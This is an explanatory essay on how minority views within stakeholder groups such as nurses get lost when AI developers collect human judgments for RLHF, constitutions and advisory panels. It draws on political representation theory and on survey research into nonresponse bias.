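# Representing dissent within stakeholder groups when gathering values for AI training

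## How the values of groups reach an AI model

AI developers collect people's judgments about how a model should behave and use them to train it. Some of these judgments come from paid workers who compare the model's answers, and others come from members of the public who fill in surveys or from doctors and clergy whom a company invites to advise. Developers and researchers often sort the judgments by group and report what nurses, women or Catholics want. But nurses disagree with one another, and a result stated for the whole group can leave out that disagreement.

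A *stakeholder group* is a set of people a developer consults because they share an occupation, identity, tradition or other stake in how an AI behaves. *Within-group dissent* is a considered position that a minority of the group holds against the majority.

Suppose a developer asks nurses whether a hospital chatbot may give a patient test results before a doctor does. Seventy percent say no and 30% say yes. A nurse who says no may be thinking of someone reading a cancer diagnosis alone at midnight, while a nurse who says yes may be thinking of someone who waits four days to hear that nothing is wrong. The setting is close to current practice. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) lists explaining lab results among the product's uses. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the proportion of calls going straight to a triage nurse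 fell by almost two-thirds when the institute trialed an AI agent on its phone line. The institute is now bringing the agent to all eight of its sites.

### Three routes into training

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large model given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues into senators, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model that has had further training, called post-training, answers in two sentences. Post-training is also when developers ask people for their judgments. The text used in earlier training carries values too, and may affect the model more, but people did not write it in answer to questions about AI.

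The best-known way of using those judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters, known collectively as the *rater pool*, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. A nurse in the pool only chooses between answers, and her choices affect the scores along with everyone else's, but she never states a rule about test results. Lambert describes RLHF as just one component of post-training today, though still the dominant way of fitting a model to human preferences.

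A developer can also write the values down in a *constitution*, a set of principles used to train a model and judge its answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that in the original method, an AI replaces the raters and ranks pairs of answers according to a document that people wrote. Anthropic has trained its Claude models with such techniques since 2023, and in January 2026 it replaced its list of standalone principles with a long text that gives reasons. Claude uses the text to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a target for training and evaluation. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final wording. Outsiders therefore influence a constitution only indirectly, through an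 employee who has to put what they said into a sentence and get it accepted.

Another route is the *stakeholder panel*, a small set of people whom a developer invites to advise because of their occupation, identity or tradition. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, among them clergy, ethicists and other scholars. The company hopes these talks might inform Claude's constitution and the values it trains. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Their feedback becomes rubrics, or lists of criteria for grading an answer. The post treats the rubrics mainly as a way to measure models, but company executives told Fierce Healthcare that the advisers also help to train the health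 features (*OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*).

In practice, developers mix these routes. The physicians rate answers, as a rater pool would, and also write criteria. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked four possible answers to each prompt in a series, and the company turned patterns in the rankings into proposed changes to the Model Spec.

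### Telling dissent from carelessness and from group differences

Some of the nurses who said yes may have had no view at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioral research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. On their account, a genuine preference tends to stay stable over time and when the question is reworded. It also fits the person's related attitudes and predicts their behavior. In one of their analyses, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

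Their tests check whether a nurse answers the same question the same way each time. If she says yes on Monday and no on Friday for no reason, her yes is weak evidence. A common shortcut is to measure agreement between raters instead. Ghafouri and colleagues note that developers filter out items on which raters disagree a lot, or give them less weight. Under that rule, the nurse question could be removed because its 70–30 split looks like bad data. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) separate errors, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, from disagreement that reflects people's perspectives, but concede that the two remain hard to tell apart in practice.

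Consistency checks also miss nurses who read the question differently. If one nurse takes "test results" to mean a cholesterol reading and another a biopsy, each can answer consistently, and their answers can differ even though they don't disagree. The developer should then fix the question before counting anyone as a dissenter.

Reporting disagreement between groups can hide dissent within them. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about the privileges that the country reserves for Malays and other indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% favored keeping them and 48% favored equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% favored keeping them, while 65% of East Malaysians favored equal treatment. A summary of each group's majority view would correctly report that most Malays and most East Malaysians disagreed, but it would omit the views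 of about a quarter of the Malay respondents and a third of the East Malaysians.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model can predict an overall figure correctly while being wrong about each group. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A, a model that swaps the two figures still predicts the overall 50% perfectly. The same problem can arise within a profession. If half of the nurses work on hospital wards and half in home care, a 30% yes vote could mean 30% in both places, or 10% on the wards and 50% in home care. Wu and Bodhwani accept using group labels to define and check whom a developer has consulted, but not to assume that a group has one canonical view. Splitting groups further doesn't solve the problem, because each split leaves fewer people per subgroup and makes the estimates less reliable.

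### Four points at which the 30% can disappear

Dissent can be lost as early as recruitment. If the nurses who say yes work mostly in home care, where they watch patients wait, and the developer recruits through the head nurses of large hospitals, few of the dissenters will hear about the exercise. A small panel can also miss them by chance. If the developer picks three nurses at random, all three will say no about one time in three. OpenAI required participants in its public survey to read English, and it acknowledged that this and other criteria introduced selection bias. Outsiders can seldom check a rater pool for such gaps. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that after 2022 the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on their raters' backgrounds.

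Whoever writes the invitation also decides which answers raters can choose from. Wu and Bodhwani point out that raters cannot pick a view that none of the candidate answers expresses. For example, if both answers have the chatbot withhold a test result, one curtly and one kindly, a nurse who wants it released can only choose between tones.

Errors can also enter when people reply. If nurses who would say yes answer less often than nurses who would say no, the yes share among the replies falls below 30%, an error that survey researchers call nonresponse bias. Collecting more replies from the same willing people does not correct it. Even if everyone attends a panel, the minority may keep quiet once the most senior person has spoken. People without an opinion can also shift the figures. A nurse who has never thought about chatbots but has to choose an answer may well choose the cautious one,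 which adds to the majority without adding a considered view.

Even when every nurse has answered, the developer still has to combine the answers. *Aggregation* is any rule that turns many people's judgments into one label, ranking, score or list of principles. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares five ways of handling raters who disagree. Applied to 100 nurses, they give quite different results:

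| Rule | What becomes of 70 noes and 30 yeses |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | All 100 answers go into training |
| Average | 0.3 on a scale from no (0) to yes (1), a score that no nurse gave |
| Majority vote | "No" |
| Random pick | "No" with a 70% chance, "yes" with a 30% chance |
| Full consensus | Nothing, because the question drops out |

Keeping every rating does not settle the matter, because the reward model is itself an aggregation rule. In the usual design, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their two scores, *r*:

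P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 70% of nurses prefer the answer that holds the result back, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The dissent does affect the gap, which would be larger if the vote were more lopsided. But 100 nurses who all waver, each choosing that answer seven times in ten, would produce the same gap, so the developer can't tell from the scores which kind of group it was. Tuning then pushes the language model toward the higher-scoring answer. If nothing limits this push, the chatbot ends up holding results back every time, not 70% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, which softens the effect but would reproduce the nurses' actual split only by luck.

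Forcing people to name a single winner can also hide agreement. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt, and let them accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three judges, so a single-winner rule would have discarded an answer that most of them accepted. But participants accepted about 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced the same result for roughly 80% of prompts. The 79% figure therefore mostly measures how readily people accept answers when they don't have to choose one, and the case for distinct cultural viewpoints has to rest on the participants' written reasons. Either way, many of the nurses who say no might accept a chatbot that releases normal results and leaves the rest to the doctor, and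 a yes-or-no question can't detect that.

The last step is choosing what to report or train on. In its work on the Model Spec, OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. It published the underlying data, so others can look for the dissent. That isn't possible when a dataset contains only averages. Xu and colleagues note that HelpSteer2, a public set of ratings, at first gave only the mean of each answer's scores, and that its makers added the individual ratings later. With panels, it can be even less clear how the results will be used. One attendee at an Anthropic meeting with religious thinkers told Scientific American, in *The pope is warning about AI*, that it was an open question what to do with the information once the company had it. For the nurses, the last step might be a single rubric line that awards points to an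 answer that sends the patient to the doctor. The project's files may record the 70–30 split accurately, but the model trains on the rubric, and the announcement may include only "nurses say no".

### One default for millions of people

A chatbot has to do something when a patient asks for a result, so training it toward one behavior is not in itself a failure. If it matched the nurses' shares by releasing results to a random 30% of patients, it would satisfy neither side. The shares matter when someone asks what nurses think, or when a hospital is deciding which behavior it wants. Xu and colleagues point to the courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and record the dissenting opinions alongside it.

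Failing to record dissent matters more when so many people use the model. According to OpenAI, more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. Much of what they read reflects defaults, which OpenAI describes as the model's "best guess" where neither the user nor the business deploying it has stated a preference. Users and businesses can override many defaults, but they need a reason to try. Hospital managers who read that nurses say no have little reason to look for the nurses who said yes, and those nurses will have their own profession's view cited against them.

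## Theories of who can speak for a group

When a developer consults a few nurses and reports that nurses object, it treats those few as able to speak for the rest. Political theorists have long argued over what could entitle anyone to speak for a group. They mostly had legislatures in mind, where voters choose their representatives and can remove them. Members of a stakeholder panel are not elected, so some of these arguments apply to AI better than others.

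### Resembling a group and acting for it

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) defines representing as making present again, and much of the later literature starts from it. Pitkin identified four ways people use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes each one and the questions that go with it. In the right-hand column, they are applied to a nurse whom a developer has invited to advise.

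| Kind of representation | What to ask | The invited nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Formalistic | Who chose her, and can they remove her? | The company chose her, and other nurses can't remove her |
| Symbolic | Do the people she stands for accept her? | Nobody has asked them |
| Descriptive | Does she resemble them? | In occupation yes, in workplace and opinion perhaps not |
| Substantive | Does she act in their interest? | Nobody can tell without knowing what she said |

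According to Wendy Salkin (2024), whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, an audience makes a person an *informal representative* by treating her as one. It might invite her to stand in for the group, take her word on what members want, or repeat her statements as if the group had made them. The group's members need not have chosen her, and she need not have agreed. A nurse might join a company's panel to talk about her own ward and then read in the announcement that she spoke for nursing. Salkin insists that this is not authorization. The nurse has influence because the company listens to her, but her profession has given her no mandate.

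### When resemblance helps

*The Politics of Presence* (Phillips, 1995) gives reasons to consult nurses themselves rather than someone who has read up on their concerns. Much democratic theory treats politics as a contest of ideas, which anyone can put forward. Phillips objected that parties bundle ideas in advance, so a concern outside every bundle tends to go unheard unless someone who has it is in the room, and that people press their own concerns harder than others press them on their behalf. *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999) quotes Phillips's suspicion that when a group is missing from a legislature, "certain voices are being silenced or suppressed". AI developers also bundle ideas when they write the prompts and, often, the candidate answers, so a participant has to raise any concern that didn't occur to them.

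Jane Mansbridge gives a "contingent yes" to descriptive representation, which means having a representative who shares one's characteristics or experience. She thinks its benefits outweigh its drawbacks under certain conditions, such as distrust between groups. Where one group has long dominated another, people may talk more freely to a representative who has lived as they have. Claudine Gay found that Black constituents were more likely to contact their member of Congress if that member was Black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study with women and found no such effect, so the benefit seems to depend on how deep the distrust is.

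Descriptive representatives also help when an issue is so new that nobody has taken a public position on it. Mansbridge calls the interests at stake *uncrystallized*. In 1993 Senator Jesse Helms tried to renew a design patent featuring the Confederate flag by amending an unrelated bill. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, noticed the amendment and persuaded enough colleagues to defeat it. She had almost certainly never mentioned the issue in her campaign. Descriptive representatives can also do good simply by holding office, where a society has long doubted that members of their group could govern or where past discrimination has left the group with little attachment to the political system.

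How a chatbot should handle a biopsy result is clearly an uncrystallized issue, which is a good reason to invite nurses. It is also a reason to invite nurses who disagree with each other, because, as Mansbridge points out, the first discussion of a new issue may define it for later ones.

Mansbridge thinks disadvantaged groups need more than one representative per viewpoint in a discussion, although in theory one is enough because an argument needs making only once. Members of these groups often need company before they will voice an unpopular view, and outsiders may not believe that others share a lone speaker's view. Her main reason is that a few people can't easily represent a group's internal disagreements. She gives the example of two Black members of Congress. William Gray, who chaired the House Budget Committee, did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget. George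 Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa. She argues that Congress represented Black Americans far better with both men than it would have with either one alone.

The greatest drawback, in her view, is *essentialism*, the assumption that all members of a group share an essential identity that nobody outside it can have. People who assume this overlook divisions within the group and treat the interests of its dominant members as those of its weaker members too. She notes that feminist appeals to sisterhood mostly reflected the concerns of white middle-class women, and that some Black feminists who objected then wrote of a single standpoint for all Black women.

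Mansbridge also describes an Illinois commission on the status of women that had 16 members, one of them a Black woman. It debated a sexual assault bill that required the accused, rather than the victim, to prove consent. Black women had particular reasons to hesitate over the requirement, given the history of lynching and the racism in policing. Mansbridge could not establish whether, or how deeply, the commission had discussed those reasons.

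Representatives who resemble a group will not necessarily act for it, either. Irene Diamond studied New Hampshire in the 1970s, when it had more women legislators than any other state, and found that most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. Mansbridge (2015), in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, adds that people may look at legislators' backgrounds instead of asking whether they are able and willing to promote good policy. Similarly, seeing a nurse on a list of advisers could keep people from asking what she advised.

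As a partial remedy, Mansbridge suggests explaining a group's seats by its history rather than its nature, making room for dissent inside the group, and writing in plurals. Writing in plurals takes no extra work, and "most of the nurses we asked said no" is a much narrower claim than "the nursing view is no".

### A shared position without a shared opinion

Iris Marion Young's *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) makes a useful distinction between three things that a representative can represent, in a chapter also published in Portuguese as *Representação política, identidade e minorias* (2006). An *interest* is what someone needs or wants to reach their goals. An *opinion* is a principle, value or priority that guides their judgment about what people should do. A *social perspective* is the experience and knowledge that come with their position in society. It supplies the questions and assumptions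 from which they start to reason but leaves their conclusions open. In Young's words, it "conditions but does not determine what one sees" (quoted in the blog post *Daily Dose of Young*, 2008).

Young's example is the *Pittsburgh Courier*, an African American weekly whose opinion pages ranged from far-right libertarianism to far-left socialism. She still finds it easy to recognize an African American perspective in the stories it chose and the questions its writers asked about them. She also recalls 1992, when several women accused Senator Robert Packwood of sexual harassment and many senators were reluctant to hold hearings. Women in Congress called a press conference to demand an inquiry. They differed in their interests and political values, and even on whether Packwood was guilty, but they agreed that the accusations were serious, which many of their male colleagues had not grasped.

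A nurse who wants the chatbot to hold results back and a nurse who wants it to release them share a perspective, since both know what patients ask on the phone and what patients misunderstand. That perspective has led them to opposite opinions. Their interests may also differ if one of them works on a triage line that the hospital hopes to automate.

This limits what a panel with one seat per group can do. A single nurse can bring much of the nursing perspective and raise questions that an engineer would miss, which may be enough for a developer who wants to know what to worry about. But she has only one opinion on test results. If the developer asks her what nurses want, a profession split 70–30 will look unanimous, whichever side she is on.

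Young doubts that one person can represent even a group's perspective. She argues that a small committee of women would represent women's perspective better than one woman could, because its members would differ in experience and judgment. She adds that a commission is representative in the political sense only if it must answer to an organized constituency. Adding seats would give the developer a wider range of views, but neither that nor choosing the nurses at random would meet this condition.

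*Does Inclusion Require Democracy?* uses the political thought of Friedrich Hayek to argue that Young contradicts herself by describing groups as fluid while wanting institutions to recognize them, which requires rigid boundaries. The objection has some force, since whoever fills a seat reserved for nurses must decide whether a midwife or a retired nurse may have it. Young concedes that reserved seats can freeze a group's identity, and in elected bodies she would use them only temporarily and as a last resort. She worries less about reserved seats on commissions, which usually have a short life and a limited task. An AI company can use that defense only while its panel is temporary.

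### Minorities inside minorities

Choosing several people from a group doesn't help much if the same kind of member always gets chosen. Cathy Cohen's *The Boundaries of Blackness* (1999) examines this problem in the response of Black political leaders and organizations in the United States to AIDS. Although these leaders had spent their careers fighting exclusion, many were slow to take up an epidemic they associated with gay men and people who injected drugs. Cohen uses the term *secondary marginalization* for cases where the better-placed members of a marginalized group shut out other members, often those they see as damaging its reputation. Leaders who want respect from the wider society have a reason to present the group as respectable. A developer that asks a community's recognized leaders for its values will get the values those leaders are comfortable presenting.

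Dara Strolovitch looked for the same pattern across many organizations in *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007). She surveyed national groups that speak for women, racial minorities and low-income people in the United States, and interviewed some of their officers at length. She sorted policy issues by which part of a group's constituency they affect. For women's organizations, violence against women counted as a majority issue, affirmative action in higher education as an issue for a better-off subgroup, and welfare policy as an issue for a worse-off subgroup. The organizations were much more active on behalf of the better-off subgroups than the worse-off ones. The officers were describing their own organizations' work and had reason to exaggerate what they did for the poorest, so the real gap may be wider than she found.

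The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes a related complaint about listeners in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020). People who want to do right by a marginalized group often decide to listen to those most affected. In practice, they defer to the members already in the room, who usually got there through education, contacts and money. Táíwò values what people learn from lived experience, but he objects that deference doesn't change who is in the room and shifts responsibility for a decision onto one person there. For example, an AI company that defers to a nurse in its conference room does nothing for a night-shift nurse in a rural clinic, who is unlikely to be there.

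Michael Saward's account helps show where such people get left out. He treats representation as a claim that somebody makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition, in which a maker puts forward a subject, which stands for an object, which is related to a referent, before an audience. In the nurses' case, the company is the maker and the panel is the subject. The object is the company's picture of nurses as a cautious profession that says no. The referent is the actual nurses, including the 30% whom that picture leaves out, and the audience is whoever reads the announcement.

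Saward doubts that groups have ready-made interests for a representative to convey. In his view, claims to represent a group help form its interests, and a claim becomes representation when an audience accepts it. Members can reject a claim about themselves only if they hear of it. A company's audience is largely customers and regulators, who may accept "nurses say no" before any nurse has seen it. Thomas Fossen argues that a group can exist before anyone speaks for it and still change when people speak for it. The nurses had given their answers before the company wrote its announcement, so the company cannot claim that there was nothing to misreport.

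### The case for speaking with one voice

A union organizer would find much of this naive, because a union's strength depends on the employer believing that nobody will settle separately. A hospital can ignore one nurse who objects to her shifts more easily than a union that speaks for all the nurses. US labor law supports this unity by having a union with majority support bargain for everyone in the unit, including the people who opposed it. In *Emporium Capwell* (1975), the Supreme Court considered a group of Black employees at a San Francisco department store who thought their union's procedures were too weak against racial discrimination. They picketed the store, demanding to deal with management directly, and the store fired them. The Court held that labor law did not protect their picketing, reasoning that separate bargaining could set groups of workers against one another.

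Professional bodies have similar reasons for unity. Hospitals adopt a standard more readily when a whole profession supports it, and a patient who hears two nurses contradict each other may trust neither.

Disadvantaged groups have more to lose from showing internal disagreement, because their opponents look for dissenters to quote. *Reevaluating the Contingent Yes* describes how people who study women in politics can seem to support having more men in office when they admit that some women represent women poorly. Young, in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, reports a version of the argument from the left, in which Todd Gitlin and David Harvey hold that movements organized around gender or race divide people who should be resisting corporate power together.

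The argument is even stronger when the group is dealing with an AI company, because the company decides whom to consult and what to do with the answers. Suppose the company wants its chatbot to release test results because customers like the feature. If nurses say no but the published answer includes 30% dissent, the company can truthfully say that nurses are divided and then do as it pleases. A no published without the dissent would be harder to override.

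No way of reporting the split removes that risk entirely. But the company ran the survey, so it already knows about the 30% and can find them whenever they are useful. Leaving the split out of the announcement hides it from everyone else. If the company publishes the whole result, outsiders can at least see that it overrode 70% of the nurses it asked.

Unlike a panel, a union that speaks with a single voice also has elected officers and members who can strike, and US law obliges it to represent fairly even the people it outvotes. Young distinguishes associations, which people set up for a purpose, from social groups, which emerge from the way people interact. An association can adopt a position by its own rules, but women as a group can't, and neither can nurses in general. If a nurses' union tells a developer that it opposes the feature, the developer can report that as the union's position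 without implying that every nurse agrees. When the developer picks the nurses itself and reports a single position, the dissenters lose their say and nobody gains bargaining power in return.

Maintaining unity also hurts some members more than others. At the department store it hurt the Black employees, and in the groups Cohen and Strolovitch describe it hurt members who were already the worst off. Young adds that groups tend to refuse to cooperate because others have kept their concerns off the agenda, so hiding a division may deepen it. Publishing a disagreement can still endanger people, for example when the dissenters belong to a persecuted religious minority and a reader could work out who they are. In such cases, a developer should withhold the details, say that it has done so, and keep a record of the split internally.

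### Which disagreements are worth keeping

Not every disagreement is valuable, and in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) try to identify which ones are. They are concerned with *perspectival homogenization*, which happens when a step in building an AI system shuts out or weakens relevant disagreement. Both a majority vote and the choice of whom to ask can do this. They focus mainly on what disagreement adds to knowledge, and draw largely on philosophy and research about how people work in groups.

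On their account, disagreement is most useful when a task is complex or uncertain, or requires knowledge of a particular situation. For routine work, differences in background may matter little. Contrary to a common assumption, they argue that disagreement matters on questions of fact as well as taste or values. In one of their examples, an evaluator spots a privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. Her colleagues don't know about those datasets and see no problem. A majority vote would discard her answer even though it is correct.

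The same example shows why Fazelpour and Fleisher want developers to collect reasons along with verdicts. The evaluator's vote alone looks like an outlier, but her explanation would let the others check it. Reasons can also lower the weight of a view if they turn out to be fallacious. A split among competent people should itself make a developer less confident in a system trained on the majority's answer. If nurses never see one another's reasons, the developer loses much of this benefit, however diverse the nurses are. They make the same complaint about newer methods that look for statements on which different groups agree, since these can also remove a disagreement without anyone arguing it out.

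They rely on *standpoint theory* to decide whom to include. A standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people develop by reflecting together on the oppression a group faces and by resisting it. Members of the group are more likely to have one, but membership alone doesn't provide it, and outsiders can acquire it. Adding raters from a marginalized group may therefore add little expertise on a subject such as hate speech, while leaving the developer falsely confident that it has covered the subject. Young is more skeptical, and denies that people in less advantaged positions are "epistemically privileged", because they too can misjudge the causes of their situation.

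Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend partnering with community leaders, civil society organizations and advocacy groups to reach people with relevant standpoints. Leaders and advocacy groups may well have the expertise, but Cohen and Strolovitch found that they tend to neglect the worst-off members. A developer that follows the recommendation should also consult some members whom those organizations did not suggest.

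### Recording a view and acting on it

Some minority views should not shape a model at all. Suppose three nurses in a hundred think the chatbot should be curt with patients who are addicted to drugs. Theorists who defend group representation readily accept excluding such views. Young argues that an opinion can be illegitimate, although a perspective in itself cannot. In her example, a liberal society has to let a small minority voice white supremacist opinions but need not help spread them. Mansbridge thinks that the choice of representatives should to some degree screen out views that are useless or harmful to everyone. Fazelpour and Fleisher say that not all minority positions merit preservation.

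These arguments are about influence and give a developer no reason to misreport what people said. The developer can record that three nurses held the view, decline to act on it and explain why. Without that record, outsiders can't check which views the developer judged harmful, and it may be tempted to apply that label to a view that is merely inconvenient. The leaders in Cohen's study could have told themselves they were protecting the group.

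In training, storing answers and acting on them can easily become a single step. If a developer trains the reward model on every rating, storing the three nurses' answers also means acting on them, if only slightly. Deleting the answers keeps them out of the model but also destroys the record. The developer can avoid this choice by archiving every answer, training on a selection, and noting which answers it left out.

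If a report lists two positions side by side, readers may think half the profession holds a view that only three nurses expressed. Fazelpour and Fleisher discuss a similar problem in models' responses to users. They favor balance where competing views are equally well justified, and proportion where there is a justified consensus. A developer can apply this approach to the nurses' answers by reporting the share who held each view and their reasons.

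### Three questions for any exercise

Suzanne Dovi, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers, distinguishes between people who are missing from a process and people who are present but silent. A dissenter can be either. A panel of clergy from ten faiths or physicians from ten specialties can look diverse and still contain nobody who disagrees with the majority of their own group. To judge whether a dissenting member could take part, it helps to know who picked the participants, whether they could answer in private, and whether the possible answers included the dissenting one.

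Dissent is visible only if it appears in what the next person uses, such as a rubric or press release, and not just in the project's files. Readers need the number of people consulted, the share who disagreed and their main reasons.

Voters can punish a representative in an election, but members of a group have no similar power over a panel that speaks in their name. In later work described in the Encyclopedia, Mansbridge also recognizes a form of accountability in which representatives explain themselves and both sides ask and answer questions. A company could offer this, but it would have to tell nurses what it has said about them, give them somewhere to object, and publish its reply. A nurse who reads that nurses say no could then ask which nurses said so and put her disagreement on record.

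## What survey research shows about people who do not answer

A company that emails 1,000 nurses about its hospital chatbot may hear back from a few hundred. Survey researchers have spent decades studying when a few hundred replies can represent the whole group. Much of their evidence comes from election polls and health surveys, which they can check against actual counts of votes or vaccinations. AI developers rarely have such counts, so they rely more on assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

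### How 30% becomes 18%

Let *y* be a nurse's answer, 1 if she would let the chatbot release test results and 0 if she wouldn't, and let *p* be her chance of replying. The average of *y* over all the nurses, ȳ, is the true yes share, and the average of *p*, written p̄, is the mean response rate. A nurse with a 40% chance of replying is twice as likely to turn up among the replies as a nurse with a 20% chance. The yes share the company should expect to see is therefore the average of p × y, divided by p̄. Subtracting the true share gives the nonresponse bias:

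bias = mean(p × y) / p̄ − ȳ = Cov(p, y) / p̄

Cov(p, y) is the covariance between the chance of replying and the answer, and it equals mean(p × y) minus p̄ × ȳ. It is zero if both camps reply at the same average rate, and negative if the nurses who would say yes reply less. The formula divides by p̄, so a given covariance produces a larger bias when a smaller share of nurses reply. The number of nurses invited doesn't appear in the formula, so inviting more won't reduce the bias.

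Suppose 700 of the 1,000 nurses would say no and 300 would say yes, but 40% of the noes reply and only 20% of the yeses. The company receives 280 noes and 60 yeses, so dissent among the replies is 60 out of 340, or about 18%, compared with 30% among all the nurses. In the formula, the mean of p × y is 0.06 and p̄ is 0.34, so the covariance is 0.06 − 0.34 × 0.30 = −0.042, and dividing by 0.34 gives the same bias of about −12 points. The company could not detect this bias from the 340 replies alone.

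Dissenters can also respond at higher rates than the majority. Duan, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Online Survey Framework*, describe surveys inside LinkedIn's apps and warn that users who dislike change are more likely to respond after a redesign. If the nurses' response rates were reversed, with 20% of the majority and 40% of the dissenters answering, the company would see 46% dissent.

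### What weighting can repair

Survey researchers usually adjust a lopsided sample with *post-stratification weighting*, which gives people from under-represented groups more weight until the group shares match the population. Suppose the nurses' replies are part of a survey of all hospital staff, and nurses make up 10% of the replies but 20% of the staff. The company gives each nurse's reply a weight of 2, so the 60 yeses count as 120 and the 280 noes as 560. Nurses now have more influence on the hospital-wide result, but measured dissent among them is still 18%, which was wrong before the weighting and remains wrong after it.

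The method assumes that, within each group used for weighting, people who reply hold the same views, on average, as people who don't. When this is true, statisticians call the nonresponse *ignorable*. Among the nurses it is not ignorable, because their opinion affects whether they reply.

Weighting replies by smaller groups sometimes helps. In the earlier example, 10% of ward nurses and 50% of an equal number of home-care nurses would say yes, so the true share is 30%. If 40% of ward nurses and 20% of home-care nurses reply, regardless of their views, the raw yes share is 23%. Doubling the weight of the home-care replies brings it back to 30%, because workplace explains all of the difference in who replied. But if the dissenters in both workplaces, those who would say yes, reply half as often as their colleagues, the company sees 10 yeses among 190 ward replies and 50 among 150 home-care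 replies. Weighting by workplace then raises the yes share only from 17.6% to 19.3%.

The replies establish very little without an assumption about the 660 nurses who did not reply. The true share who would say yes could be anywhere from 6%, if all 660 would say no, to 72%, if they would all say yes.

### More replies, same error

In 2008 Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and the size of its bias, though people often judge surveys by their response rates. They examined 959 estimates from 59 surveys for which the bias was measurable. The National Academies cite the result in explaining why survey organizations can't remove bias simply by raising response rates.

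In the nurse example, if reminders double both response rates, to 80% and 40%, the overall rate rises from 34% to 68% but measured dissent stays at 18%. If the reminders work mainly on nurses who already trust the company, and the rates become 60% and 25%, measured dissent falls to 15%. A survey that only 5% of each group answers would be noisy, but it would have no nonresponse bias on this question. The covariance also differs from question to question, so the same 340 nurses could represent opinion on night shifts well but opinion on chatbots poorly.

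Response rates may still be useful. The survey methodologist Wagner (2017) describes a reanalysis in which Brick and Tourangeau treated the data as 59 surveys instead of 959 separate estimates and gave each survey a composite bias score. Their results depended somewhat on how they built the score, so the weak correlation across single estimates doesn't settle whether surveys with low response rates are worse overall.

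Sheer size is no safer a guide. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote the bias formula for any dataset, using whether each person actually replied in place of the chance that they would. He then split the covariance into a correlation and two standard deviations, which gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that replied, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which is larger the more evenly people are split. ρ, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*, is the correlation between whether people replied and what their answers are. The identity is exact as long as people's recorded answers are their real ones. For the nurses, *f* is 0.34, σ is 0.46 and ρ is −0.19.

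Correlations far weaker than −0.19 are enough to ruin a large survey. Using a large academic survey of the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation that small, he calculated, answers from 2.3 million people would estimate Trump's share about as well as a random sample of 400. By the same arithmetic, 34,000 replies from 100,000 nurses with the response rates above would be about as accurate as a random sample of 14. Meng warns that collecting more data with this problem makes people more confident in wrong estimates.

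Statisticians had an unusually good way to check surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses given. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys of Americans with the CDC's count. By mid-May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses a wave, was 14 points too high. An Axios–Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. In April, the Facebook survey's weekly estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

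The Facebook survey did not weight by education or race, and adults without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. The missing weights can't fully explain its error, because the Household Pulse weighted by both and was still far off. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos poll using only age and gender, roughly as the Facebook survey did. The poll's overestimate grew by one point, to 2 points, while the Facebook survey's overestimate at that time was 11 points. Most of the difference must have come from something other than weighting, most likely recruitment. Ipsos recruits its panel by mail from a list of home addresses and supplies tablets to people without internet access.

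Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that the team checked also missed the CDC figure, so the poll's small size does not explain its accuracy.

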